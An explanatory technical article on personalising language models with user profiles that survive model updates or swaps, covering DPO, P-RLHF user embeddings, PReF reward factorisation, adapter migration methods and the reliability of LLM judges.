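# Model-independent user profiles and portable preference protocols for personalising language models

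## What it means for a user profile to outlast a model

Personalisation adapts a language model's responses to one person, using what that person has said, chosen or corrected before. For example, a user might spend six months trimming an assistant's long answers, repeatedly asking where its claims came from, and picking the shorter draft whenever it offers two, until it gives her brief answers with sources unprompted. If the provider then replaces the model, or she moves to a competitor, what carries over depends on how the assistant stored her preferences. A line of text such as "wants short answers with sources" can be added to the input of any later model, but a few million numbers fitted to the old model may be useless without it.

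The *generator* is the language model that writes the response, and the *profile* is whatever the system stores about the user's preferences. A *model swap* replaces the generator but keeps the profile.

### Learning from choices between two answers

Much of the work on personalisation starts from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses and a label saying which one the user preferred: she asks when a law takes effect, sees three lines with a source and a page without one, and picks the three lines. To learn from such choices, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response depends on the gap between the two rewards:

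$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual recipe. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers. They then fit a reward model, a network that outputs $r$, to a set of labelled pairs, and finally train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A penalty, scaled by a constant $\beta$, keeps the language model close to the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting point.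 Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the same paper introduced, does away with the separate reward model. The best solution to the RLHF problem has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for $r$ gives the reward as $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, the extra term cancels, and what is left is a loss that developers can minimise directly:

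$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

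The preference pairs are plain text, so a developer can train another model on them. The result of the training, however, is stored in $\theta$, the parameters of one particular model, as a change from a particular reference model. Computing the loss also requires the probability that the model assigns to a given response, which is unavailable for a black-box model because outsiders can only send it text and receive text back.

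In their standard form, both methods pool labels from many people and so serve an average user. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formulates the personal version with a reward $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ is the user, and an ideal model for each $u$. Fine-tuning a separate model for every customer is too expensive, and one person rarely supplies enough labels to train one. *Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes a coarser option that sorts people into personas and adapts to the persona.

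### Inference and generation

The affordable alternative is to share one generator among all users and give it something about the user at hand. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *POPI*, a system that summarises each user's preferences as text, split this arrangement into two functions:

$$z = f(s), \qquad y = g(x, z)$$

The signals $s$ are whatever evidence exists about the user, such as past conversations, a self-description, or a few preference pairs. Preference inference, $f$, turns these signals into a representation $z$. Conditioned generation, $g$, produces the response $y$ from the new prompt $x$ and $z$. In the running example, $s$ is the half-year of conversation and $z$ is the note about short, sourced answers.

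The split covers preferences that hold whatever she asks next, because $z$ does not depend on $x$. But the general formula in Zhang and colleagues' survey includes a step that can fetch different records from the user's history for each new prompt. A system that works this way stores the raw history as the profile.

The profile $z$ may be a vector. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) uses user embeddings, lists of learned numbers that stand for one user inside a particular model, and trains them together with that model. A soft prompt is similar, and consists of learned vectors placed before the input, where word embeddings go. In *APM*, a benchmark for style personalisation, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) build a soft-prompt vector whose length must equal the width of the generator's word embeddings. They train the component that produces this vector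 jointly with extra weights on the generator. A generator with a different embedding width cannot take the vector, and one with the same width can take it but has not been trained to give its numbers the same meaning.

A profile may also be a short list of weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a user by how much each of several shared reward functions counts for her, so the list is useless without those functions. A profile may instead be a tag. In one method that Spohn and colleagues test, a small classifier reads the user's conversations and picks one style principle and a direction, such as "be persuasive" or its opposite. The system then adds the matching instruction to the prompt. Finally, a profile may be ordinary text.

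In POPI, Chen and colleagues argue for writing user profiles as text because every language model already takes text as input, whereas a vector ties the inference step to the one model that consumes it. They want a profile inferred once to stay effective with a different generator, including one with another architecture or one behind a commercial API, and they call this property *generator-transferability*. They also treat it as a test of the inference step, since a failure to transfer shows that the step has picked up quirks of its original generator.

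When a profile fails to improve a new model's output, the cause may not be the profile. The model may be too weak to follow any profile well, or it may already write the way the user likes by default, which leaves the profile little to add. A legible profile can also be ineffective, because "short" may yield two sentences from one model and two paragraphs from another.

### Three kinds of change

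A provider may update a model or replace it with a different one, or the user may switch to another provider, and a profile can survive one of these changes but not another.

An update keeps the architecture and vocabulary but changes the parameter values. Updates like this are common. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) count at least three changes to Apple's on-device model between mid-2025 and June 2026. They study personal adapters, which are sets of extra weights, tens of megabytes in size, that a phone trains on the user's history and applies on top of a frozen model. In one task, the model tags films as each of 19 users would, choosing from 15 tags. Adapters trained for Qwen3-4B loaded without trouble on a later release with the same architecture, but accuracy was 7.2 percentage points lower than when the same adapters ran on the old model. It fell for 18 of the 19 users,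 and 23% of the answers that had been right changed.

Khan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PortLLM*, got better results with a similar object, a patch that they plugged into an updated model without further training. It performed comparably to fresh fine-tuning. But the patch held knowledge of a domain, and they tested it on general question-answering and reasoning datasets. The nineteen film-taggers are a small sample, but they more closely resemble a user with individual tastes.

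The difficulty is clearer with a different model. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, while Qwen3.5-2B has 24. Three-quarters of the newer model's attention layers are of a different type, and its vocabulary is larger, at about 248,000 tokens compared with 152,000, so the old adapter has no matching place to attach. When the new model used an adapter for tagging films that contained no information about the user, its accuracy was 15.4 points lower than the old personal model's.

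Changing providers adds an institutional barrier. The user ordinarily does not have the parameters of either model, so they can transfer only text or other plain data, and only if the old provider releases it. If the old provider does not release the signals $s$, the new provider cannot run its own $f$ on them.

Papers often report that a personalisation method works on several models. A developer who trains user embeddings on Llama and then trains new ones from scratch on Mistral has shown that the method is portable, but has not transferred any user's embedding. A *portable profile* is one that the new generator can use without retraining. The difference matters most for users whose history is no longer available, because retraining depends on it. In Chen and colleagues' film-tagging experiments, retraining on the new model more than restored the lost accuracy, but the phone had to keep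 every label the user had ever given. On the upgrade to Qwen3.5-2B, the retrained model scored 2.4 points above the old personal model.

Their own system, Heirloom, avoids keeping the labels. It runs the old personalised model one last time on stored film descriptions, records its answers, and trains a new adapter to reproduce them. This is still retraining, and it requires a working copy of the old model, which a customer who has left a commercial provider does not have.

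Xie and colleagues organise their survey around the familiar division between training-time and inference-time methods, but this division does not determine which profiles are portable. Guided decoding, for example, happens at inference time and leaves the generator's parameters unchanged, but it adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, which a black-box model does not expose.

### A yardstick for what survives

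Comparing the user's experience before and after a swap would mix two things, since the new model may be better or worse for everybody. A fairer comparison stays within the new model. The following measure is this reference's own and does not come from the literature:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{score with the carried profile} - \text{score with no profile}}{\text{score with a profile built for the new model} - \text{score with no profile}}$$

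Suppose the score is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the new model's response beats its own default response. In this example with invented numbers, the win rate is 50% with no profile, 65% with the carried profile, and 75% with a profile built for the new model from the same signals. The carried profile then retains 15 points of a possible 25-point gain, or 60%.

The share of the benefit that an old profile retains can fall below zero, if the profile does harm, or exceed 100%, if it happens to beat a profile built for the new model. The figure is unreliable when personalisation helps little. If the new profile wins only 52% of the time, a measurement error of two points can move the result from 0% to 100%. The figure also depends on the scale. An old profile that wins 65% of the time, against 75% for the new one, retains 60% of the gain in win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry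 model, those win rates correspond to reward gaps of 0.62 and 1.10, so the same profile retains 56% of the gain in reward.

Few studies measure all three scores, but Chen and colleagues do for Heirloom. On the upgrade to Qwen3.5-2B, the impersonal adapter's accuracy is 15.4 points below that of the old personal model, and the retrained adapter's is 2.4 points above it. The migrated adapter is at most 1.7 points below the retrained one, so the share retained is roughly 90% or more. Because Heirloom trains a new adapter, this figure measures how well the migration worked, not how well a profile works when carried over unchanged.

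### Who decides which answer wins

Unlike film tags, open-ended responses have no single right answer, so the better one is usually chosen by an LLM judge. This is a language model that compares two responses and, in personalisation work, uses a description of the user to decide which suits them better. The practice took hold with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Those judgements were about general quality, not how well a response suited a particular user.

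In the same paper, when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. When they padded a list with reworded copies of its own items, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 9% of the time. They suspected that judges also favour their own writing but had too little data to confirm it. Those models are long out of date, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) still finds all three faults in judges that handle images as well as text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) singles out self-preference as a direct threat to the validity of evaluations.

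The effect of response order is easy to control by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the verdict holds. A judge's preference for its own outputs matters less when both responses come from the same model, as they do when a personalised response is compared with that model's default. A bias toward longer responses is harder to remove, and it would make a working profile look worse for a user who wants short answers.

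When Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about her, a judge rated the result as more personalised than an ordinary response. A carried profile could likewise raise the score merely by being present. One safeguard would be to replace the "no profile" condition in the yardstick with a stranger's profile. Their benchmark instead assigns preferences to users at random, so enthusiastic writers may want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in the next. The style the judge favours is then as likely to lower a response's score as to raise it, and a model that ignores the user scores zero on average.

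Findings conflict on how well LLM judges match human judgements. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine annotators gave 419 judgements, and the judge agreed with their majority vote in 90% of cases. *Puda* (2026) found correlations of only 0.45 to 0.53 between judge scores and the average of eight human raters, who agreed only moderately with one another. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 users of a personalised research assistant and asked LLM judges to predict how satisfied each had been. The judges never did better than always guessing the most common answer.

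Much of the conflict probably comes from whom the researchers asked. The annotators behind the 90% figure were graduate students who, like the LLM judge, matched responses to somebody else's profile. Balepur and colleagues asked the people the profiles described, who objected, among other things, that the profiles overstated their expertise. A win rate from an LLM judge is therefore decent evidence that a new generator follows a profile, but much weaker evidence that the user would be content. Direct evidence from users is scarce. Among 31 papers on personalisation from one major 2025 conference, Balepur and colleagues counted 17 that relied on LLM judges and two that ran studies with real end users.

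## P-RLHF: user embeddings trained together with the model

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, by Li, Zhou, Lipton and Leqi, presents P-RLHF (personalised RLHF), a method that trains user embeddings together with the language model. The tests in an early workshop version from 2024 covered only summaries. The third and newest version, from December 2024, also covers conversations with real people.

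### One reward for everybody

Standard RLHF and DPO fit a single reward to the labels of all annotators. Suppose ten people compare the same two answers, one long and one short, and seven prefer the long one. If $s$ stands for the reward of the long answer minus the reward of the short one, the training loss on this pair and its derivative are

$$L(s) = -7\log\sigma(s) - 3\log\big(1-\sigma(s)\big), \qquad L'(s) = 10\,\sigma(s) - 7$$

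The loss is lowest at $\sigma(s)=0.7$, a reward gap of about 0.85. Li and colleagues prove the general result that a reward model that can fit each pair freely predicts exactly the share of votes a response received.

If each of the ten people always prefers the same length, the estimate of 0.7 is wrong for all ten. It is 0.3 too low for the seven, whose true probability is 1, and 0.7 too high for the other three, whose true probability is 0. A second lemma covers any two groups. If the majority makes up a share $p$ of the annotators and the groups' true probabilities differ by $d$, the estimate is off by $(1-p)d$ for the majority and by $pd$ for the minority. The minority's error grows with the majority's share, reaching 0.9 at nine to one when $d = 1$.

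Training on an estimate of 0.7 will push the language model strongly towards the long answer. The lemmas cover only the reward, but this effect follows from the form of the DPO solution. Training multiplies the reference model's odds of the long answer over the short one by $\exp(s/\beta)$, here $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.5$, the value that Li and colleagues use for summaries, the factor is 5.4. At $\beta=0.1$, which they use elsewhere, it is about 4,800, and all ten people get the long answer.

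The argument applies only where the model has no information that distinguishes the annotators. If the three who like short answers say so in their prompts, their prompts differ from the others' and training no longer pools all the votes. The case for learned vectors therefore depends on preferences that people show in their choices but don't mention when they describe themselves.

### What the user model contains

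Each training example in P-RLHF contains a preference pair, an identifier for the person who made the choice, and any text that person supplied about themselves. The user model turns the identifier and text into vectors of the same width as the generator's word embeddings.

The text goes into the explicit part, which contains nothing learned about the individual. The generator looks up its own embedding for each token of "wants short answers with sources", as it would for any input. The implicit part depends only on the identifier, and Li and colleagues describe three forms of it. In the uniform form, all users share one embedding, which may be empty, and the method falls back to ordinary RLHF. In the individual form, user $i$ has

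$$e_i = e_0 + o_i$$

where $e_0$ captures what users have in common and $o_i$ is her own offset. In the cluster form,

$$e_i = V w_i$$

where $V$ holds the embeddings of $K$ typical users and $w_i$ is a list of $K$ weights that mixes them.

The choice of form changes how much the provider has to store. Li and colleagues usually give each user ten vectors. For GPT-J 6B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, which makes 40,960 per person, or about 61 million for 1,500 people. With ten clusters, the shared table $V$ has about 410,000 numbers and each person adds ten weights. Ten weights are few enough for a user to take elsewhere easily, but they have no meaning without $V$.

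The system places the implicit vectors first, then the explicit ones, then the prompt. The implicit vectors thus act as a soft prompt. To train them, Li and colleagues adapt DPO into P-DPO. Let $\Delta(u)$ be the usual DPO quantity, with the user's information $u$ supplied to the model in training but not to the reference model:

$$\Delta(u)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

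If $t$ is the user's text, $i$ her identifier and 0 the identifier of an unknown user, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{P-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\sigma(\Delta(t,i)) + (1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta(t,0))\big]$$

The term with $i$ fits the user's own vectors. The term with 0 uses the same pair but leaves out who made the choice, so it trains the generic embedding $e_0$. A new user starts with $e_0$ and the embeddings of any text they provide. The constant $\alpha$, usually 0.5, balances the two terms.

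Minimising this loss changes the generator as well as the vectors. Li and colleagues train the generator with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. All users share these additions. Training thus fits the generator and the vectors to each other, and not to any other generator or set of vectors.

### Three tests on three models

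The most controlled experiment uses TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries and the identity of the worker who compared each pair. Li and colleagues replaced the ten busiest workers' choices with simulated ones, so that seven workers always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. They then trained GPT-J 6B on 23,299 comparisons without any text about the workers.

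Ordinary DPO ranked the two summaries correctly in 75% of comparisons for the average majority worker and in 25% for the average minority worker. P-DPO raised these figures to 89% and 94%. For workers absent from the training data, both methods scored about 55%, because a vector fitted to one person's choices doesn't help predict another person's.

When the trained model summarised 50 new posts, it gave the three minority workers empty summaries. Li and colleagues consider this the ideal result, because a worker who always prefers the shorter summary gives the highest reward to a length of zero. The training data contained no empty summaries, so the model could not have copied them. This is convincing evidence that a few vectors can steer a generator. It also shows a weakness of learning from pairs alone, since a person who always picks the shorter draft still wants a draft, and her choices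 do not show how short is too short.

A smaller test in the appendix shows a weakness of the cluster form. The simulated workers fall into exactly two groups, but with two clusters, accuracy for the minority was only 51%, little better than chance. With five clusters, it was 95%. Two clusters could have represented the two groups, but training needed extra clusters to separate them.

The P-SOUPS experiment has six artificial users, each with one preference, such as answers that a primary-school pupil could follow, answers only a doctoral student could follow, or answers in an unfriendly tone. GPT-4 had labelled between 8,239 and 9,356 comparisons for each user. Li and colleagues trained Tulu-7B on these labels without showing it the stated preferences. On 50 new instructions, GPT-4 preferred P-DPO's answers to ordinary DPO's 91% of the time. P-DPO also won 70.24% of comparisons with the original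 Tulu-7B when that model's prompt included the user's true preference. Its win rate in these comparisons ranged from 90% for the user who wanted concise answers to 48% for the user who wanted full background.

Li and colleagues treat the prompted model as an oracle, the best performance P-DPO could be expected to reach. The 70% result doesn't show that vectors store a preference better than a sentence does, because the two models also differed in training. P-DPO was trained on about 48,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4, which later judged the two models using the same six wishes. The prompted model had no such training. A fairer test would have been against a model trained on the same comparisons with the wish written out. A real person also wouldn't make 9,000 choices.

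The PRISM dataset is closer to ordinary use, with 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants described themselves, stated what they wanted from an assistant and chose between answers. For this experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and gave ordinary DPO the same user descriptions as P-DPO, which made it a much stronger baseline. GPT-4o judged the answers using each person's description and feedback. Against ordinary DPO, P-DPO won 64.47% of comparisons in its individual form, 61.84% with ten clusters and 65.79% with 100 clusters. All three versions also won at least 60% of comparisons against the answers that participants had chosen in the original conversations.

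These figures come from 76 samples from 20 people. Even if the samples were independent, the 95% interval around 64.47% would run from about 54% to 75%. Li and colleagues conclude that the cluster form works best on PRISM, but 65.79% and 64.47% differ by only one win out of 76 (50 versus 49). They also count a tie as a win for both sides, so two equally good models that tied on a fifth of the prompts would each score 60% rather than 50%.

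Ten of the 20 people were new to the model and had no personal vectors. Any advantage for them must come from the generic embedding or from the way P-DPO trained the generator. The main table combines their results with those of the ten known users, so it cannot show how much the personal vectors contributed.

### The same vector in another model

Li and colleagues use a different generator in each of their three experiments and train new user vectors from scratch each time. The experiments therefore show that the method works with different generators, but not that user vectors trained with one generator can be used with another.

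After the language model is replaced, the user's own text still works as input, but the implicit vectors may not. Even if they have the right number of dimensions for the new model, their values can mean something different in it, as a two-dimensional example can show.

Suppose the model shortens its answers in proportion to the dot product of the user's vector with $b=(1,0)$, and adds sources in proportion to its dot product with $c=(0,1)$. The user who likes short answers with sources has the vector $u=(1,1)$, so both products equal 1.

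Now make a second model by turning every internal direction of the first by 90 degrees anticlockwise, word embeddings included. Turning two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged, so the two models respond identically to any text. In the second model, however, the relevant directions are $b'=(0,1)$ and $c'=(-1,0)$, and the old user vector gives

$$b'\cdot u = 1, \qquad c'\cdot u = -1$$

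The user still gets short answers, but the model now leaves out the sources. One of her two preferences has been reversed, and no error message appeared when the vector loaded. Rotating her vector to $(-1,1)$, along with everything else, brings both products back to 1.

If the rotation were 30 degrees, the products would be 1.37 and 0.37, so both preferences would remain, but in the wrong proportions. An update that continues training from the old weights may resemble this milder case. There is no reason to expect a model trained from random weights to share the old directions. Real models also differ by more than a rotation, so there may be no exact correction.

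*Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023) found a similar problem outside personalisation. It moved soft prompts for recalling facts between models that all had 768-dimensional embeddings, and the prompts worked extremely poorly in their new models. The exceptions were pairs where one model had been distilled from the other, probably because the smaller model had started from the larger one's embeddings. Replacing each vector with the nearest word did not help, and reduced accuracy on the original BERT model from 48% to 1%.

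Newer models give a somewhat better result. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Apple trained soft prompts that help Qwen3-VL-8B find objects in specialised images, then loaded them unchanged into Qwen3.5-9B. Mean average precision, a detection score out of 100, rose from 9.9 without the prompts to 10.7 with them, compared with 14.7 for the same prompts on the old model. The transferred prompts therefore closed about 17% of the gap. They raised the score by 2.9 points on 13 datasets but lowered it by 3.1 on seven. With user profiles, a similar average gain could leave a third of a provider's users worse off than with no profile.

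The 17% is not the share of the benefit retained, which can't be calculated because the researchers did not train a prompt for the new model. For adapters, Chen and colleagues report all the necessary numbers in the Heirloom film-tagging experiments. After the update that kept the architecture, the new model scored 44.5% with a non-personalised adapter, 51.6% with the old personal adapter copied over, and 58.3% after retraining on the user's labels. The copied adapter thus retained about half of the benefit. P-RLHF would have both problems, since its user vectors and its shared LoRA weights would each have to work with the new model.

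### Retraining, mapping and imitation

The simplest fix is to keep the preference pairs, which are plain text, and run P-DPO again on the new model. But the provider must then store every user's choices indefinitely and pay for a training run at each upgrade. Starting from the old parameters does not seem to help. On the same-architecture update, Chen and colleagues found that retraining from a copy of the old personal adapter was one point less accurate than starting from the impersonal one.

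An alternative is to learn a map from the old embedding space to the new one, which is equivalent to finding the rotation in the example. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, projected soft prompts into the spaces of other models and used them as a starting point for further training. *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts* (2022) argued that training such a map through the new model can take as much computation as training a new prompt. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* (2023) avoided this training by describing vectors by their similarity to reference points that both models share, since a rotation leaves these similarities unchanged.

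All of these moved one prompt for one task, where the computation needed to train the map is a serious objection. The objection is much weaker with thousands of users, because one map can serve them all. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Start Over*, tested this with PUMA, a small network that converts users' soft prompts for a new model. They fitted one vector per user to a frozen Llama model with one billion parameters, then moved the vectors to a Llama model with three billion. The models had to predict users' ratings of films and local businesses and their clicks on news.

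On one-to-five-star film ratings from 30,287 Amazon users, the typical error was 0.914 stars with converted vectors, 0.941 with vectors retrained from scratch and 1.235 with random vectors. When Zhao and colleagues trained the map on only 2,000 users, training took about half an hour instead of 24 hours, and the error was still only 0.932. After a chain of conversions through five models from different families, the error was 0.928, so errors did not accumulate.

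Surprisingly, a converted vector beats one fitted directly to the new model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a shared map generalises better than thousands of vectors learned in isolation. But the map also has 88 million trainable parameters, whereas retraining fits one vector per person to a frozen model from about 39 ratings. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better rating prediction in general, rather than from carrying over each user's taste. Training the map on vectors shuffled between users would help to separate these two effects, which the comparison with random vectors does not do.

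Still, unlike retraining, PUMA could let a provider convert the vector of a user whose history it had deleted, because the map can be trained on a small group of other users. A user moving to a competitor could not do this alone, because training the map requires access to the new model's internals, along with old vectors and records from enough other users. Converting P-RLHF's vectors would require more still, because P-DPO also trains the generator to respond to them, whereas Zhao and colleagues leave both generators frozen. *PromptEmbedder* (2026) uses a single trained matrix to carry soft prompts to new models, but these prompts are for representing texts as vectors, not for representing users.

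Attempts to translate adapter weights directly, without any data, have had less success. *Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) aligns the main directions of the two models' weight matrices and projects the old adapter onto those of the new model. The average relative gain over the unadapted model was 0.85%, against 0.98% for adapters trained on the new model. Because the trained adapters hardly helped, there was little to transfer, and the small gap between the two averages is weak evidence that the method works. Where training helped most, with Llama-3.2-3B on the HellaSwag test of common sense, it raised accuracy from 56.6% to 60.9%, while the transferred adapter reached 56.7%.

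Chen and colleagues used LoRASuite, a different published mapping, to move personal adapters from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. Film-tagging accuracy was 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter. Further training on 100 of the user's labels raised the adapted model's accuracy only to 26.2%.

Chen and colleagues' own method avoids translation by training the new model to imitate the old personalised one. It can also work without the user's old inputs. With 512 public film descriptions as prompts, accuracy on the three upgrades ended 0.5 to 1.9 points below that of the old personalised model. When a non-personalised version of the old model supplied the answers for the user's own films, accuracy ended 10.6 to 15.0 points below, so most of the benefit came from the personalised model. A P-RLHF provider could try the same method by generating answers for each user with the old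 system. However, on headline writing, the only free-text task Chen and colleagues tested, retraining on the user's own labels did better.

### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Despite these difficulties, the vectors can store preferences that a user has never put into words and may not be aware of. The best evidence is a variant of the PRISM experiment in which Li and colleagues gave P-DPO no text about the users, while ordinary DPO kept its descriptions of them. On the 20 people from the main table, P-DPO won 51% of comparisons, which is no advantage once ties count for both sides. On a larger random sample of 70 people and 256 conversation turns, it won 65% and was the better model for 73% of the people. The larger sample deserves more weight, although GPT-4o again judged the comparisons.

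Converting a learned vector into text can lose much of its content. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the researchers had the old model describe the objects it was looking for with the soft prompt active, then condensed the descriptions into a written instruction. On the new model, the soft prompt's raw vectors beat the written instruction on 18 of 20 datasets, by an average of 2.3 points, even though the vectors had lost most of their value in the transfer. This goes against the expectation that text always transfers better, but the text was already weaker on the old model, where it scored 12.5 to the vectors' 14.7, so some of the loss came from writing the instruction rather than from changing models.

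The film-tagging experiments allow a similar comparison with plain history. Chen and colleagues prompted the new model, with its impersonal adapter, with the eight films from the user's history that were most similar to the film being tagged, each with the user's tag.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, impersonal adapter | 38.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
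| The same, with eight tagged films in the prompt | 39.4 | 49.8 | 50.9 |
| New model, retrained on the user's labels | 56.7 | 61.2 | 57.2 |
| Share of the retraining gain from the eight films | 3 | 21 | 55 |

A profile made of eight examples is as portable as a profile can be, but on two of the three upgrades it provided a fifth of the benefit or less. These models are small, and larger ones may make better use of examples. Eight films are also a small part of each person's history, which runs from 92 to 251 films, and a written summary of the whole history might capture more.

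## PReF: a user as weights on shared reward functions

P-RLHF fits its user vectors to one generator. PReF (personalisation via reward factorisation) keeps the profile outside the generator. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that people differ mainly in how much they care about a few common qualities, so they write each user's reward as a weighted sum:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_i^j\,\phi^j(x,y)$$

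All users share the base reward functions $\phi^1,\dots,\phi^J$, which a small separate network computes from the prompt and the response. User $i$'s profile consists only of her weights $\lambda_i$. Shenfeld and colleagues use eight functions in one experiment and six in another, so a profile is six or eight numbers, compared with the 40,960 per person that P-RLHF stored for GPT-J.

Suppose there are two functions. The first measures how well a response cites its sources, the second measures its length, and the user who likes short answers with sources has weights of 0.8 and −0.5. She asks when a law takes effect. Three lines with a source score 1.5 and 0.4 on the two functions, and a page without a source scores 0.5 and 2.0. Her rewards are

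$$r_{\text{short}} = 0.8(1.5)-0.5(0.4)=1.0, \qquad r_{\text{long}} = 0.8(0.5)-0.5(2.0)=-0.6$$

The gap is 1.6, and the Bradley-Terry model turns it into a probability of $\sigma(1.6)=0.83$ that she picks the three lines.

### Learning the functions

PReF learns the base functions from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where a 1 means that the user preferred the first response. It treats the entries as noisy draws from the probabilities $\sigma(\Lambda^\top\Phi)$, where $\Lambda$ holds every user's weights and $\Phi$ holds the difference in base scores for every pair.

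Both factors are unknown, and training them together from a random start can lead to a poor solution. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore begin with a singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large table by the product of two thin ones. They train the network, a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters, to reproduce the resulting $\Phi$. Then they adjust the network and the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, with a penalty on large weights. Without the decomposition, results varied much more between runs, especially for new users.

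The method needs many people to judge the same pairs of responses, which PRISM's design rules out, so Shenfeld and colleagues simulated these judgements. For each of 2,262 contentious prompts, they took a response from the dataset and had Qwen 2.5 7B rewrite it to suit a randomly chosen participant. For each pair, GPT-4o then role-played 50 participants, using their profiles, and chose between the two versions as each one. The roughly 110,000 choices fill about 3% of the table of participants and pairs.

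PReF's other dataset, Attributes, is entirely synthetic. It has 84 simulated users with two traits each, such as concise and formal, and GPT-4o both wrote the responses and chose between them for each user. When GPT-4 later described the main axes of the learned scores, its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the traits given to the simulated users.

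### Ten answers from a new user

Once the functions are fixed, finding a new user's weights is an ordinary logistic regression with six or eight unknowns. The user compares pairs of responses, and PReF picks each pair to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible. It keeps track of that uncertainty with the matrix

$$H_t=\sum_{s<t}\sigma'(\lambda_t^\top\phi_s)\,\phi_s\phi_s^\top+\beta I$$

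where $\phi_s$ is the difference in base scores for pair $s$, $\lambda_t$ is the current estimate of the weights, $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function, and $\beta$ here sets the penalty on large weights. The eigenvector $\nu$ of $H_t^{-1}$ with the largest eigenvalue is the mixture of functions that the earlier answers pin down least. PReF generates one response with base scores near $\tfrac12\nu$ and another near $-\tfrac12\nu$. If the first questions had all contrasted long and short answers, the next would contrast sourced and unsourced answers of similar length. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

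### Steering the generator

The reward only ranks responses, so a separate generator has to write them. The simplest way to use the reward is best-of-N, in which the generator writes N responses and the system sends the one with the highest reward. This requires only the generator's text, so it works with a black-box model. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Shenfeld and colleagues instead used value-augmented sampling, which shifts the probability of each next token according to an estimate of the reward the finished response will receive. Neither method changes the generator's parameters.

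### Volunteers and simulated users

For the human evaluation, Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers (25 according to their appendix), all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned the volunteer's weights from the first 15 choices, using the reward functions trained on Attributes. The other 15 comparisons each paired GPT-4o's default response with a personalised one. GPT-4o rewrote its default many times with random pairs of traits, and the rewrite that scored highest under the volunteer's learned weights was used as the personalised response.

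The personalised response won 67% of the time, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. The interval is about twice as wide as it would be for 420 independent choices. This fits the large differences between volunteers, some of whom nearly always preferred the personalised response while others were close to indifferent.

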